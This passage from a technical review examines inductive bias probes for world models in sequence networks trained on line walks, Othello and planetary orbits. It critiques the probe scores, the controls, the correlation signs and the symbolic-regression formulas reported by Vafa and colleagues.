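where G is the set of admissible functions. Replacing m_D with m*_D in the formula for I gives the oracle's extrapolative predictability, I*.

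For linear functions with independent standard Gaussian weights, I* is minus the squared distance between the two states. Suppose each label is w · s, where s is the vector of numbers that describes the state and w is the vector of weights. The oracle recovers w exactly, so its predictions for two states s and s′ differ by w · (s − s′). The square of this difference, averaged over all w, is the squared distance between s and s′. For example, the states (0, 0) and (3, 4) are a distance of 5 apart, so I* is −25. This holds only roughly in the orbital experiments, because selecting among 50 random projections changes the distribution of w.

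The final step is to group pairs of inputs by I*, average the model's own I within each group and plot the averages against I*. If the model extrapolates like the oracle, the points lie on the 45-degree line. They lie on a flat line at 0 if the model always outputs the same number, and on a flat line below 0 if its outputs vary in ways unrelated to the states. The printed formula groups pairs by non-negative values of I*, but I* can't be positive, so the groups must refer to the size of the loss, −I*.

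Points can fall on the line even when the model's predictions are wrong. A model that returned the oracle's answers with the sign reversed would produce points on the line, since reversing every sign leaves the squared differences unchanged. A model can also follow the states closely and still miss the line. If each of its predictions were half the oracle's, as might happen when fine-tuning stops early, the squared differences would be a quarter of the right size.

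### How R-IB and D-IB follow from the general version

For binary labels, let ℓ be 0 when two predictions agree and 1 when they don't, and let H contain only the identity. Then −I(x, x′) is the share of datasets on which the predictions for x and x′ differ.

If a fair coin toss sets each state's label and every state has a labelled example, I* can take only two values, so the curve reduces to two points. I* is 0 for inputs in the same state, because the oracle always gives them the same output, and −1/2 for inputs in different states. The model's average is raw R-IB − 1 at I* = 0 and minus the raw D-IB at I* = −1/2. A perfect learner has a raw R-IB of 1 and a raw D-IB of 1/2, which puts both points on the 45-degree line.

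### What the orbital experiments compute

Vafa and colleagues compute their published orbital curve from distances between predictions rather than from the formula itself. They sample 2,000 inputs and compute the Euclidean distance between the oracle's predictions for each pair. They divide the range of these distances into 20 equal-width bins and compute the mean distance between the model's predictions for the pairs in each bin.

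This is close to the general version. If we treat the 100 predictions for each input as a vector, the distance between two vectors is ten times the square root of the mean squared difference, so it contains the same information as I for that pair. The sign is reversed, so a small distance means high predictability.

Different ways of averaging the distances within a bin can give different results, however. For two pairs with distances of 1 and 3, the mean distance is 2, but the square root of the mean squared distance is 2.24. Bins of equal width can also contain very different numbers of pairs, and a point at the far end of the curve may depend on only a few. Printing the number of pairs in each bin would show which points to trust.

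### How the budget moves the scores

The scores depend heavily on the number of training examples. In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues vary this number for five networks pretrained on Othello, with fine-tuning fixed at 100 steps. The five include a basic recurrent network (RNN) and two state-space models, Mamba and Mamba-2. State-space models are a newer design that, like RNNs, carries a summary of the sequence from one step to the next.

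| Network | R-IB, 10 examples | R-IB, 500 examples | D-IB, 10 examples | D-IB, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.815 | 0.475 | 0.384 | 0.930 |
| LSTM | 0.750 | 0.483 | 0.374 | 0.832 |
| Transformer | 0.862 | 0.578 | 0.363 | 0.853 |
| Mamba | 0.821 | 0.654 | 0.456 | 0.864 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.848 | 0.644 | 0.453 | 0.886 |

With more data, R-IB falls and D-IB rises for every network. A reader would therefore conclude that the extra data weakened the bias towards the board if they saw only the R-IB scores, but strengthened it if they saw only the D-IB scores.

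A likely reason is that a nearly constant function fits a very small dataset well. If ten examples are all in different states, the more common label covers 62% of them on average, by chance. With 500 examples it covers only about 52%, so a network has to distinguish between inputs to do much better than chance. As it begins to do so, it separates many inputs that are in different states, but also some that share a state.

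The transformer's two scores add up to 1.23 with ten examples and 1.43 with 500, so its predictions become more closely related to the board rather than just trading one score for the other. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* reports that the easier a feature is to extract from a pretrained model, relative to a competing feature, the less evidence the model needs in fine-tuning to prefer it. This gives a reason to expect the transformer's change. If the state is present in a network but harder to extract than some shortcut, the network may follow the shortcut after ten examples and the state after 500.

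The ranking of the networks also changes with the number of examples. The transformer has the highest R-IB of the five with ten examples, but with 500 it comes third, behind both Mamba models.

The number of fine-tuning steps also matters, though less evenly. This table is for 100 examples.

| Network | R-IB, 10 steps | R-IB, 500 steps | D-IB, 10 steps | D-IB, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.759 | 0.550 | 0.631 | 0.868 |
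| LSTM | 0.805 | 0.553 | 0.510 | 0.615 |
| Transformer | 0.775 | 0.714 | 0.585 | 0.629 |
| Mamba | 0.775 | 0.683 | 0.730 | 0.710 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.766 | 0.673 | 0.663 | 0.692 |

The transformer's scores change little, and its R-IB has reached 0.712 by step 50. Both of the RNN's scores change a lot. The LSTM's R-IB drops far more than its D-IB rises, so their sum falls from 1.32 to 1.17. The LSTM's predictions are more closely related to the board after 10 steps than after 500, so longer training doesn't always bring out more of what a network learned in pretraining.

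Scores are therefore comparable only when the number of examples and the number of steps are the same. Even then, one network may fit its training data perfectly while another fits only part of it. A single pair of scores per network is weak evidence for a ranking, so it is more informative to repeat the measurement at several budgets and plot R-IB against D-IB, with the training accuracy at each point.

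### Controls

The control is an untrained network with the same architecture and random starting weights, fine-tuned on the same datasets with the same budget. Its score comes from the architecture and the fine-tuning, so only the difference between its score and the pretrained network's can be attributed to pretraining.

An experiment by Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, shows why this control is needed. They trained networks to predict the next step of a simulated supernova, and none learned to do it well. They then tried to recover the gas's internal energy with a linear probe, a linear model that predicts a quantity from a network's activations without changing the network. Its average error was 140%. When they instead fine-tuned all the network's weights to predict the energy, the error fell to 18%, and the correlation with the true values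 was 0.71.

Internò and colleagues conclude that the network learned the task during fine-tuning, so the result doesn't measure what it had learned before. Fine-tuning an untrained copy on the same data would test this explanation directly. If the copy also had an error of about 18%, pretraining would have contributed nothing. Their experiment measures accuracy on one quantity, not agreement across many small datasets, so it doesn't show that R-IB or D-IB would be inflated in the same way. But with any method that updates the weights, researchers may credit pretraining with something the network learned during fine-tuning.

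A weakness of this comparison is that an untrained network may fit the data more slowly and so have a worse fit after the same number of steps. Comparing the two networks at equal training accuracy as well as at equal steps would show how much of the gap is due to speed.

An oracle is a learner that receives the true state. If it can't extrapolate from the datasets, a poor score for the network is only weak evidence against the network. The oracle has biases too, so the result can depend on which one the experimenter picks. For orbits, Vafa and colleagues tried a linear map and a neural network with two layers of five units, and found similar results. For forces, their oracle averages the known values at the two most similar states. None of these oracles resembles a transformer. Fine-tuning the same kind of network on the true states instead of the sequences would be a closer comparison.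 It would separate a failure to work out the state from a general difficulty in learning from 100 examples.

The starting weights in pretraining, the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the fine-tuning examples are all random. All 100 fine-tuned copies come from one pretrained network, so averaging over them can't show whether another pretraining run would have led to a different bias. Finding out requires pretraining several networks. Ghosh and colleagues repeated each experiment three times with the same pretrained model but newly sampled training strings, which tests how much the results depend on the data.

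The experimenter can measure the noise in fine-tuning by fitting two copies of the model to the same dataset with different seeds and counting how often their predictions differ. These differences don't necessarily lower R-IB, because the learner could be picking at random between two functions that each give the same prediction for all inputs in the same state.

**Standard errors over datasets.** The experimenter computes a score for each of the 100 datasets, then divides the standard deviation of these scores by 10, the square root of 100, to get the standard error. The dataset is the right unit because all the pairs within one dataset come from the same learned function. Two thousand inputs form about two million pairs, but these give a less precise score than two million independent observations would.

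Even a perfect learner's score varies between datasets, because the coin tosses vary. In the example with three states, its rescaled D-IB on a single dataset is either 0 or 4/3. The standard deviation is 0.58, so the standard error over 100 datasets is 0.058, and a measured score of 0.9 or 1.1 would not be unusual. With five equally common states, the standard error is about 0.03. Vafa and colleagues' results include a number in brackets after each score. For D-IB on the five-position line, these numbers are all close to 0.03 for the pretrained networks, which is about the size expected of a standard error over 100 datasets.

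Two networks should be compared on the same datasets, by taking the difference in their scores on each one. If a dataset happens to give every state the same label, even a perfect learner scores 0 on D-IB, and taking the difference removes this effect because it is common to both networks. The standard error still reflects only the random sampling of datasets. The Othello inputs all come from openings that lead to one randomly chosen board, so checking whether another board would give the same result requires a new set of held-out inputs.

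## Results on line-walking and Othello sequences

Vafa and colleagues ran the inductive bias probe on two kinds of move sequence, walks along a line and games of Othello. They pretrained a basic RNN, an LSTM, a transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 to predict the next move. The networks nearly always chose legal moves but didn't always score well on R-IB and D-IB. Scores were good on the shortest lines and fell as the line got longer. The Othello scores are harder to interpret, because pretraining lowered some of them while making the networks much better at new tasks about the board.

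### What the networks learned to predict

Each walk consists of 100 random legal moves. Vafa and colleagues pretrained a separate network for each line length from two to five positions, on 10 million tokens. The Othello games have at most 60 moves, and their training set has 7.7 million tokens.

To check the pretraining, they recorded how often each network's most probable next move was legal. On the five-position line, all five networks scored 100%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because staying put is legal everywhere, so a network that always predicted "stay" would also score 100%. The prediction loss would be more informative. On this line, the lowest possible average loss is 0.974 nats per move given the walker's position, and 1.093 without using any earlier moves.

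The check is more informative for Othello because no Othello move is always legal. Two versions of the paper are in circulation, with the same scores for line-walking but different results for Othello. In one, the networks' top moves are legal 89.0% to 91.5% of the time, and in the other, 99.2% to 99.9%. From here on, "the 90% networks" and "the 99% networks" refer to these two sets of results.

### Scores on the line

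These are the scores for five positions, with standard errors of about 0.03. A perfect learner scores 1 on both.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 | 0.574 | 0.749 | 0.803 |
| LSTM | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.921 |
| Transformer | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 |
| Mamba | 0.260 | 0.571 | 0.771 | 0.866 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 | 0.617 | 0.785 | 0.864 |

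The untrained transformer's two scores add up to 1.01, almost exactly what a learner gets if its predictions are unrelated to position. Pretraining raises the sum to 1.16 for the transformer and 1.70 for the LSTM, with the other three in between. If the published scores follow the rescaling described earlier, the pretrained LSTM gives the same label to two walks that end at the same position 89% of the time, and the pretrained transformer does so 74% of the time.

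Every network therefore learned something about position that transferred to arbitrary new labels, and the LSTM learned a lot. A hundred labelled walks almost always include all five positions, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain the transformer's errors.

The transformer may do worse because of how it keeps track of a running total. Since illegal moves never occur, the walker's position is always 1 plus the number of R's minus the number of L's. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar task, adding a list of numbers modulo m. They trained networks from scratch and searched for the smallest training set sufficient to learn the task. When the training data gave only the final sum, transformers failed on all but the easiest settings, while recurrent networks learned with larger moduli and longer lists.

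With modulus 5 and a maximum length of 20, a transformer needed about 1,700 examples if it could write out the partial sums after reading the list, and about two million if it had to give a partial sum as it read each number. Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that a recurrent network has to update a stored state at every step, so it can reuse one rule at every length. They found that transformers tended to learn a separate solution for each length.

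If the line transformer does this too, its predictions for two walks that end at the same position should be less similar when the walks differ in length. An investigator could test this with the stored predictions. About 1% of pairs among the 2,000 held-out walks have equal length, and about a fifth of those end at the same position, so roughly 4,000 pairs are available to compute a separate R-IB. Until that test is done, the comparison with modular addition is only suggestive, because Vafa and colleagues' networks had been trained on 10 million tokens of walks before they received any labels.

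Scores fell as Vafa and colleagues added positions, and the transformer did worse than the other networks throughout. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Chang describes the bias towards the true state as "pretty good" for two or three positions. Three positions is the longest line on which the legal moves reveal the position. The walker can't go left from the first position or right from the last, and it can do both only from the middle. With four positions, the two middle ones allow the same moves. A network that grouped walks by their legal next moves would therefore get perfect scores on lines of up to three positions and lower D-IB scores on longer ones. However, a longer line also requires the network to count further, which could lower the scores by itself.

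### The Othello transformer gets worse scores and better transfer

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello networks on three ordinary functions of the board:

- *majority tiles*: whether black or white has more discs
- *board balance*: whether black has more discs in the top half or the bottom half
- *edge balance*: whether black has more discs along the edges

A network that has learned the board should find these easier than an untrained one. For the transformer among the 99% networks, pretraining had these effects:

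| | Untrained | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| R-IB | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| D-IB | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Accuracy on majority tiles | 0.754 | 0.956 |
| Accuracy on board balance | 0.855 | 0.965 |
| Accuracy on edge balance | 0.967 | 0.996 |

The inductive bias probe indicates that the transformer lost some of its bias towards the board during pretraining, but its results on the transfer tasks indicate that it learned a great deal about the board.

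The majority task is a fairly demanding test because flips decide who is ahead, so a network can't solve it by remembering where players put their discs. Black and white alternate, so without flips they would nearly always be level or one disc apart. Placement does help predict individual squares, though. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a linear decoder that uses placement and ignores flips predicts whether a square is black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.76. An untrained network may get to 0.754 on majority tiles from simpler information, such as who moved last, since every move adds to the mover's discs and takes at least one from the opponent. Reaching 0.956 requires information about flips, or something that closely tracks it. This agrees with *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which describes a similar transformer as updating an internal board and then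 using it to find the legal moves.

The untrained transformer scored well on the inductive bias probe, even though its only information about Othello came from 100 labelled sequences. Its R-IB and D-IB add up to 1.55, against 1.33 after pretraining. The most likely explanation is the choice of test inputs. As described earlier, duplicate sequences raise R-IB, and a network can tell most different boards apart by the length of the sequence, so a high sum on these inputs doesn't require any knowledge of the board.

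This explains the high starting point but not the drop in D-IB. The drop may occur because the pretrained network generalises between similar boards. Two boards that differ in the colour of one disc have different labels half the time under coin-toss labels, but nearly always share a label under majority tiles. A network that has learned to represent similar boards in similar ways will tend to extend a label from one to the other, which helps on majority tiles and lowers D-IB.

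The postulated world model doesn't determine the prediction for an unlabelled board, so borrowing the prediction from a similar board is a sensible guess and not clearly a mistake. In the line-walking task, the line has too few positions for this to matter much.

The investigator could test this explanation with the stored predictions by grouping pairs of boards by how many squares they differ on and computing the rate of agreement in each group. If the pretrained transformer generalises by similarity, agreement should fall gradually as the number of differing squares rises. The untrained transformer should show less of this pattern among boards with the same number of discs.

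The two tests also use very different amounts of training. The transfer tasks allow 5,000 fine-tuning steps, with a label at every point in the game, while the inductive bias probe uses 100 steps and 100 examples. Transfer accuracy mostly shows what fine-tuning can bring out of a network given plenty of data, whereas D-IB shows how the same network extends arbitrary labels to new inputs after training on a few examples. Both results can be correct, in which case a low D-IB is poor evidence that the network didn't learn the board.

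### Do better scores go with better transfer?

Vafa and colleagues claim that networks with better scores on the inductive bias probe transfer better to functions of the board. They support this with correlations between transfer performance and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) across ten networks (five architectures, each untrained and pretrained), but they print the correlations without their signs. When transfer is measured by accuracy, the printed values for the 90% networks are 0.442 on majority tiles, 0.752 on board balance and 0.543 on edge balance.

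The signs can be recovered from the published scores. These are the figures for the 90% networks, with the ratio worked out for each.

| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Ratio | Majority | Board | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, untrained | 0.240 | 0.987 | 18.46 | 0.825 | 0.865 | 0.963 |
| RNN, pretrained | 0.558 | 0.845 | 3.60 | 0.857 | 0.907 | 0.967 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.506 | 0.672 | 1.54 | 0.831 | 0.892 | 0.965 |
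| LSTM, pretrained | 0.649 | 0.448 | 1.18 | 0.880 | 0.923 | 0.981 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.714 | 0.840 | 4.46 | 0.798 | 0.880 | 0.968 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.668 | 0.593 | 1.64 | 0.889 | 0.924 | 0.983 |
| Mamba, untrained | 0.342 | 0.933 | 5.10 | 0.866 | 0.904 | 0.976 |
| Mamba, pretrained | 0.597 | 0.734 | 2.24 | 0.882 | 0.928 | 0.986 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.490 | 0.936 | 7.66 | 0.864 | 0.903 | 0.972 |
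| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.590 | 0.732 | 2.20 | 0.901 | 0.925 | 0.990 |

The ratios have a mean of 4.81, and the majority accuracies have a mean of 0.859. The correlation is

r = Σ(x − 4.81)(y − 0.859) / √( Σ(x − 4.81)² × Σ(y − 0.859)² ),

where x is a network's ratio and y is its accuracy. The top line comes to −0.673, and the two sums under the root are 243.4 and 0.00937. This gives r = −0.673/1.510 = −0.45. The same calculation gives −0.75 for board balance and −0.54 for edge balance.

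The sizes match the printed values to within 0.01, a difference that rounding in the table can explain. But all three signs are negative, meaning that networks with a higher ratio had lower transfer accuracy.

The untrained RNN has a large influence on the correlations. Its ratio of 18.46 is more than twice the next highest, and it contributes −0.468 of the −0.673 in the top line. This ratio is very imprecise because 1 − D-IB is only 0.013. Changing D-IB by one standard error (0.002) moves the ratio to about 16 or 22. Without this network, the correlations are weaker but still negative, at −0.28, −0.46 and −0.38.

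For the 99% networks, the ratio gives correlations of about −0.48 on majority tiles and −0.96 on edge balance, while the printed values are 0.477 and 0.960. The untrained RNN has a ratio near 23 in that version and an edge-balance accuracy of 0.816. The other nine networks have edge-balance accuracies between 0.952 and 0.996, so the −0.96 correlation mostly reflects the gap between the untrained RNN and the rest.

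In that version, the caption of the transfer table gives a different ratio, R-IB/D-IB. Using this ratio on the scores for the 90% networks makes the correlations positive, at 0.36, 0.61 and 0.50, but their sizes don't match the printed ones. The ratio is also a poor measure of bias towards the state, because it rises when a network fails to distinguish boards. The pretrained LSTM has the highest ratio of the ten, 1.45, because it has the lowest D-IB.

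The ratio may be a bad summary. The sum R-IB + D-IB is a fairer test of the claim because, unlike the ratio, it doesn't become unstable when D-IB is close to 1. For the 90% networks, the sum's correlations with accuracy on the three tasks are −0.34, −0.20 and −0.16. The untrained transformer has the highest sum of the ten and the lowest accuracy on majority tiles.

The transfer table does show that pretraining improved accuracy for all five architectures on all three tasks, in both versions of the paper. Pretraining also lowered D-IB for all five of the 90% networks, so comparing pretrained with untrained networks is enough to produce a negative correlation between accuracy and the ratio. Comparing only pretrained networks would avoid this, but there are just five of them, and the RNN has the highest ratio and the worst majority accuracy in both versions. A proper test would need many pretrained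 networks, for instance with different amounts of pretraining, and transfer tasks with as few examples as the inductive bias probe uses.

### Grouping boards by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that if the networks don't extrapolate by the true state, they may instead use the *next-token partition*, which groups states that allow the same next moves. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting legal moves, which directly encourages it to learn these groups. On the five-position line, the partition has three groups: position 1, positions 2 to 4, and position 5. In Othello, many different boards fall in the same group because they allow the same next moves.

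To test the idea, they split D-IB in two. One part uses only pairs of different states with the same legal moves, and the other uses pairs whose legal moves differ. A learner that followed the partition exactly would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The Othello scores here are for the 99% networks.

| Network | Line, same moves | Line, different moves | Othello, same moves | Othello, different moves |
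|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every network distinguishes states less well when they have the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues report that all the gaps are statistically significant, though the two Othello scores for the LSTM among the 90% networks, 0.447 and 0.448, differ by only 0.001.

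The direction of the difference fits the hypothesis, but grouping states by their legal moves explains only part of the low D-IB. On the line, about 40% of the pairs in different states have the same legal moves, and 0.4 × 0.626 + 0.6 × 0.710 gives 0.676, almost exactly the transformer's overall D-IB of 0.677. If the transformer had distinguished those pairs as well as the others, its D-IB would have risen only to 0.710. The same change would have closed half of Mamba's gap to a perfect score.

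In Othello, pairs of boards with the same legal moves barely affect the transformer's D-IB, which is 0.624 overall and 0.625 on boards with different legal moves. The scores could be this close only if same-move pairs make up at most about 1% of the total. Even perfect scores on those pairs would raise the overall D-IB by less than 0.01. Something else must explain why the transformer so often fails to separate boards with different legal moves. It might treat two boards as more similar the more their legal moves overlap, but testing this would require a score for each degree of overlap.

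### Are the boards just more alike?

States with the same legal moves also tend to be more alike in other ways, and this alone could produce the gap. On the line, two different positions with the same legal moves are 1.33 steps apart on average, while those with different legal moves are 2.2 steps apart. Suppose a learner confuses nearby positions regardless of their legal moves, with a D-IB of 0.6 for positions one step apart, 0.8 for two steps and 1 for anything further. It would score 0.67 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.82 on the rest. That gap of 0.15 is about as large as the ones in the table.

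Comparing pairs of positions that are the same distance apart would separate the two explanations. Positions 1 and 2 are one step apart, as are 2 and 3, but only 2 and 3 allow the same moves. If the network groups walks by legal moves, it should distinguish 2 from 3 less well than 1 from 2. If it only confuses neighbours, it should distinguish both pairs about equally well. The same test works for positions two steps apart, comparing 2 and 4 with 1 and 3.

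For Othello, the investigator would match pairs of boards on the number of discs and the number of squares that differ, then compare pairs with the same legal moves against pairs with different ones. Matching on discs is essential because the test boards come from openings of different lengths, so they differ in the number of discs and often in whose turn it is. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses a similar control when comparing a network's internal states. It pairs states that lead to the same token several steps later but have different next tokens, so a shared next token can't explain any similarity between them.

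The untrained networks provide another control, which needs no matching. They haven't learned which moves are legal, so any gap between their two D-IB scores must come from the inputs. Vafa and colleagues report the split only for pretrained networks.

The strongest test of whether networks group boards by legal moves or by appearance would be to change the rules of the game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) built MetaOthello, a set of Othello-like games that share a syntax but have different rules. Suppose two networks learn games with the same flipping rule but different rules about where a player may move. Any sequence that is legal in both games leads to the same board, but the legal next moves can differ, so two boards may have the same legal moves in one game but not in the other. If the networks group boards by legal moves, such a pair should get similar predictions from one network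 and different predictions from the other. If they group boards by appearance, the game they learned should make little difference.

### Wrong boards with the right legal moves

Vafa and colleagues give a second piece of evidence for the partition. They fine-tuned pretrained Othello networks to output the whole board, then checked whether each predicted board was exactly right and whether it allowed the same legal moves as the true board. Many predicted boards had errors but still allowed exactly the same moves. The Mamba models had difficulty recovering full boards, but consistently got enough of each board right to preserve its legal moves.

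This too has a less interesting explanation. Many discs have no effect on the next move, so a board with one or two random errors will often have the right legal moves by luck. To rule this out, the investigator could take the true boards, change as many squares as the network got wrong, and count how often the legal moves stay the same. The changes should fall on each square about as often as the network's errors do, because some squares are harder to predict than others. The network's errors tend to avoid the squares that affect the legal moves only if its boards keep those moves more often than the altered boards do.

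Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained a transformer on random Othello games. They found that its activations encoded squares better when those squares affected which moves were legal, and that the difference grew in deeper layers.

They also traced the source of the training signal for each kind of square by splitting the gradient (the direction in which training changes the weights) into parts. The part from the error on the next move had a positive measured influence for squares that matter to that move (95% confidence interval 2.85 to 12.38), and an influence indistinguishable from zero for the others (−4.69 to 2.74). The other squares still received a signal from two sources. The network uses information from earlier positions to predict later moves, and it applies the same weights at every position,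 so what it learns where a square matters carries over to positions where it doesn't.

Rofin and colleagues conclude that the direct signal produces the bias towards the next-token partition. This is an inference, because their experiments measure what the activations encode, not how the network extrapolates from a few labels. Their result still makes the partition hypothesis more plausible and helps explain the transfer results. The transformer was best at learning the squares that matter for the next move, but it also learned the others, and counting black and white discs requires all of them.

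## Results on planetary orbits and the dispute over them

Johannes Kepler found that a planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let him predict its position without knowing why it moved. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse by a force between the planet and the sun. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that had learned to predict positions had also learned Newton's mechanics, and concluded that it hadn't. In a 2026 reply, Liu and colleagues trained transformers and found that a linear probe could read the force from their activations almost perfectly. The two results don't contradict each other, because the groups used different data and measured different things. But the groups disagree about why the original transformer failed to learn Newton's mechanics.

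### How well the transformer predicts positions

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets around a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. They ignored the planets' pull on each other, which is tiny compared with the star's. They recorded each system as a sequence of 1,000 observations, spaced a week apart in half of the systems and six months apart in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next token, making 25 passes over 20 billion tokens.

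On new systems, the predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values. This result is weaker than it sounds because most planets move little between observations. The table gives the mean squared error of the transformer and two crude rules.

| Prediction | One step ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The orbit's mean position | 7.53 × 10⁻² | 1.39 × 10⁻¹ |
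| The planet's last known position | 1.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.04 × 10⁻² |
| Transformer | 1.90 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.74 × 10⁻⁵ |

A baseline that predicts the planet won't move has an R² of 0.998 one step ahead, measured against the orbit's mean, so a high R² is weak evidence that the transformer predicts orbits accurately. Comparing errors gives better evidence. The transformer's error is about 6,000 times smaller than the baseline's one step ahead, and still about 1,000 times smaller after 100 steps. The size of the errors suggests that the unit of length is 50 AU. If so, the transformer is typically off by 0.007 AU one step ahead, which is half the width of a bin and close to the best that its tokens allow.

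### What happened when the task changed

For the inductive bias probe, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the transformer on 100 datasets whose labels were linear functions of the state. The points on the resulting curve are far from the 45-degree line. The transformer made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states. As explained earlier, this could happen if the transformer represents orbits some other way, so the researchers also tested force directly.

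They fine-tuned the transformer on the eight planets of our solar system and labelled 1% of the points on each path with the force vector. A path has at most 1,000 points, so each planet had ten labels or fewer. The transformer predicted the force poorly at the remaining points, while the oracle predicted it well.

The oracle averages the forces at the two most similar labelled states, without using Newton's law. On a circular orbit with ten evenly spaced labels, neighbouring labels are 36° apart, so the average of two of them is at most 18° off in direction. A learner could therefore do well on this test just by treating nearby positions alike. The transformer didn't extend the labels sensibly even to neighbouring points on the same path, which is a more basic failure than not knowing the law of gravitation.

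### Five formulas from one network

To find what law the predictions implied, Vafa and colleagues used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They first fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force in thousands of two-body systems. They gave the search program, PySR, the transformer's predictions at 1,000 points, along with the true masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r. The program could combine the masses and distance using addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. They repeated the search on five samples of points, which they called galaxies.

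| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

When the search used the oracle's predictions, it returned Newton's law, m₁m₂/r², for all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

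The searches can't support that conclusion. All five samples are random draws from the same test set, and all the predictions come from the same fine-tuned network, a single function. If the searches return five unrelated formulas for one function, it is likely because none of the formulas describes it well and each search returns a different poor fit.

The formulas also look like fits to noise. Three of them don't contain the distance. A planet's mass is at most 0.001 solar masses, so the formula for sample 2 is constant to within a few millionths if m₁ is the planet's mass, and the formula for sample 5 is constant to within 0.1% if m₂ is the planet's mass. In the formula for sample 4, adding 8569.2 inside the sine has the same effect as adding 5.22.

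A formula search can miss a law that a network has partly learned. Suppose the network's predictions were Newton's values plus random errors ten times as large. Newton's law would reduce the squared error by only 1% compared with a constant. With 1,000 points, an unrelated formula would reduce it by 0.1% on average by chance, and the best of a thousand unrelated formulas would reduce it by about 1%. A program that tries many more formulas than that could easily select an unrelated one instead of Newton's law.

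The oracle doesn't rule this out, because its predictions are much more accurate than the transformer's. The experimenters chose test points whose states closely resembled those in the training data, which suits a method that averages similar states. A fairer control would add random errors to the oracle's predictions until they were as inaccurate as the transformer's, then run the same search.

The range of the forces creates another difficulty. Planet masses vary by a factor of 10,000, star masses by a factor of ten and squared distances by a factor of nearly 20,000, so the largest forces are about two billion times the smallest. Fine-tuning minimised the squared error and the search minimised the absolute error, so a few heavy planets close to their stars dominate both. Taking logarithms would reduce this problem. Newton's law becomes

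log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log r,

and an ordinary regression on the logarithms of the predictions (where they are positive) would estimate the three exponents, with standard errors. If the exponent for distance came out at −1.6, a reader would know how far the network was from the inverse-square law. The published formulas give no such measure.

The five searches are therefore decent evidence that the predictions are not close to Newton's law, but they provide little information about what the transformer does instead. The modified two-body experiment described earlier supports the same conclusion. Its search returned m₁/exp(r), which leaves out one of the masses and makes the force fall by a factor of about 22,000 between r = 10 and r = 20. Under Newton's law, the force would fall by a factor of four.

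### The same problem in a prompt

In the small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro described earlier, the prompt specified that a planet was orbiting a sun at the origin but labeled the forces "outcomes".

A model that identifies the outcomes as forces needs only one of the ten labels on each orbit to calculate the rest, because the force is k/r² and k is constant along the orbit. In Vafa and colleagues' example prompt, the force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at the position (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance from the sun is 728.3, so k is 0.02118. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, which gives a force of 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

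Most of the models' predictions were poor. Formula searches on those predictions supported this, though they returned simpler formulas than for the orbit transformer. But each model had to write out all 450 values in one reply, so it may have failed to recognise the inverse-square law, or recognised it but failed to apply it hundreds of times. Asking the models for the rule, or for only three of the missing values, would separate these explanations.

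These models date from mid-2025, and newer tests mostly measure something different. In *NewtonBench* (2025), language-model agents interact with simulated systems to uncover the laws behind them. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in particle physics where GPT-5.2 Pro simplified a set of hand-calculated expressions, found the pattern in them and conjectured a general formula. Another version of the model then proved the formula in about 12 hours.

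Finding that formula was far harder than dividing a constant by r². But GPT-5.2 Pro started from expressions physicists had already worked out, whereas the orbital prompt tests whether a model applies mechanics to numbers not identified as forces. The 2025 results therefore can't be used to judge current models, and the newer results don't directly replace them. Repeating the original test would take only five prompts per model.

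### Smoother inputs and a shorter context

Liu and colleagues first examined the tokens as a possible cause of the failure. The network represents each of the 7,000 bins by a vector of 768 numbers, its *embedding*. The embeddings start out random, so neighbouring bins have no more similar embeddings than distant ones, and the network has to learn the order of the bins from data. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a bin's coordinate from its embedding had an R² of about 0.86.

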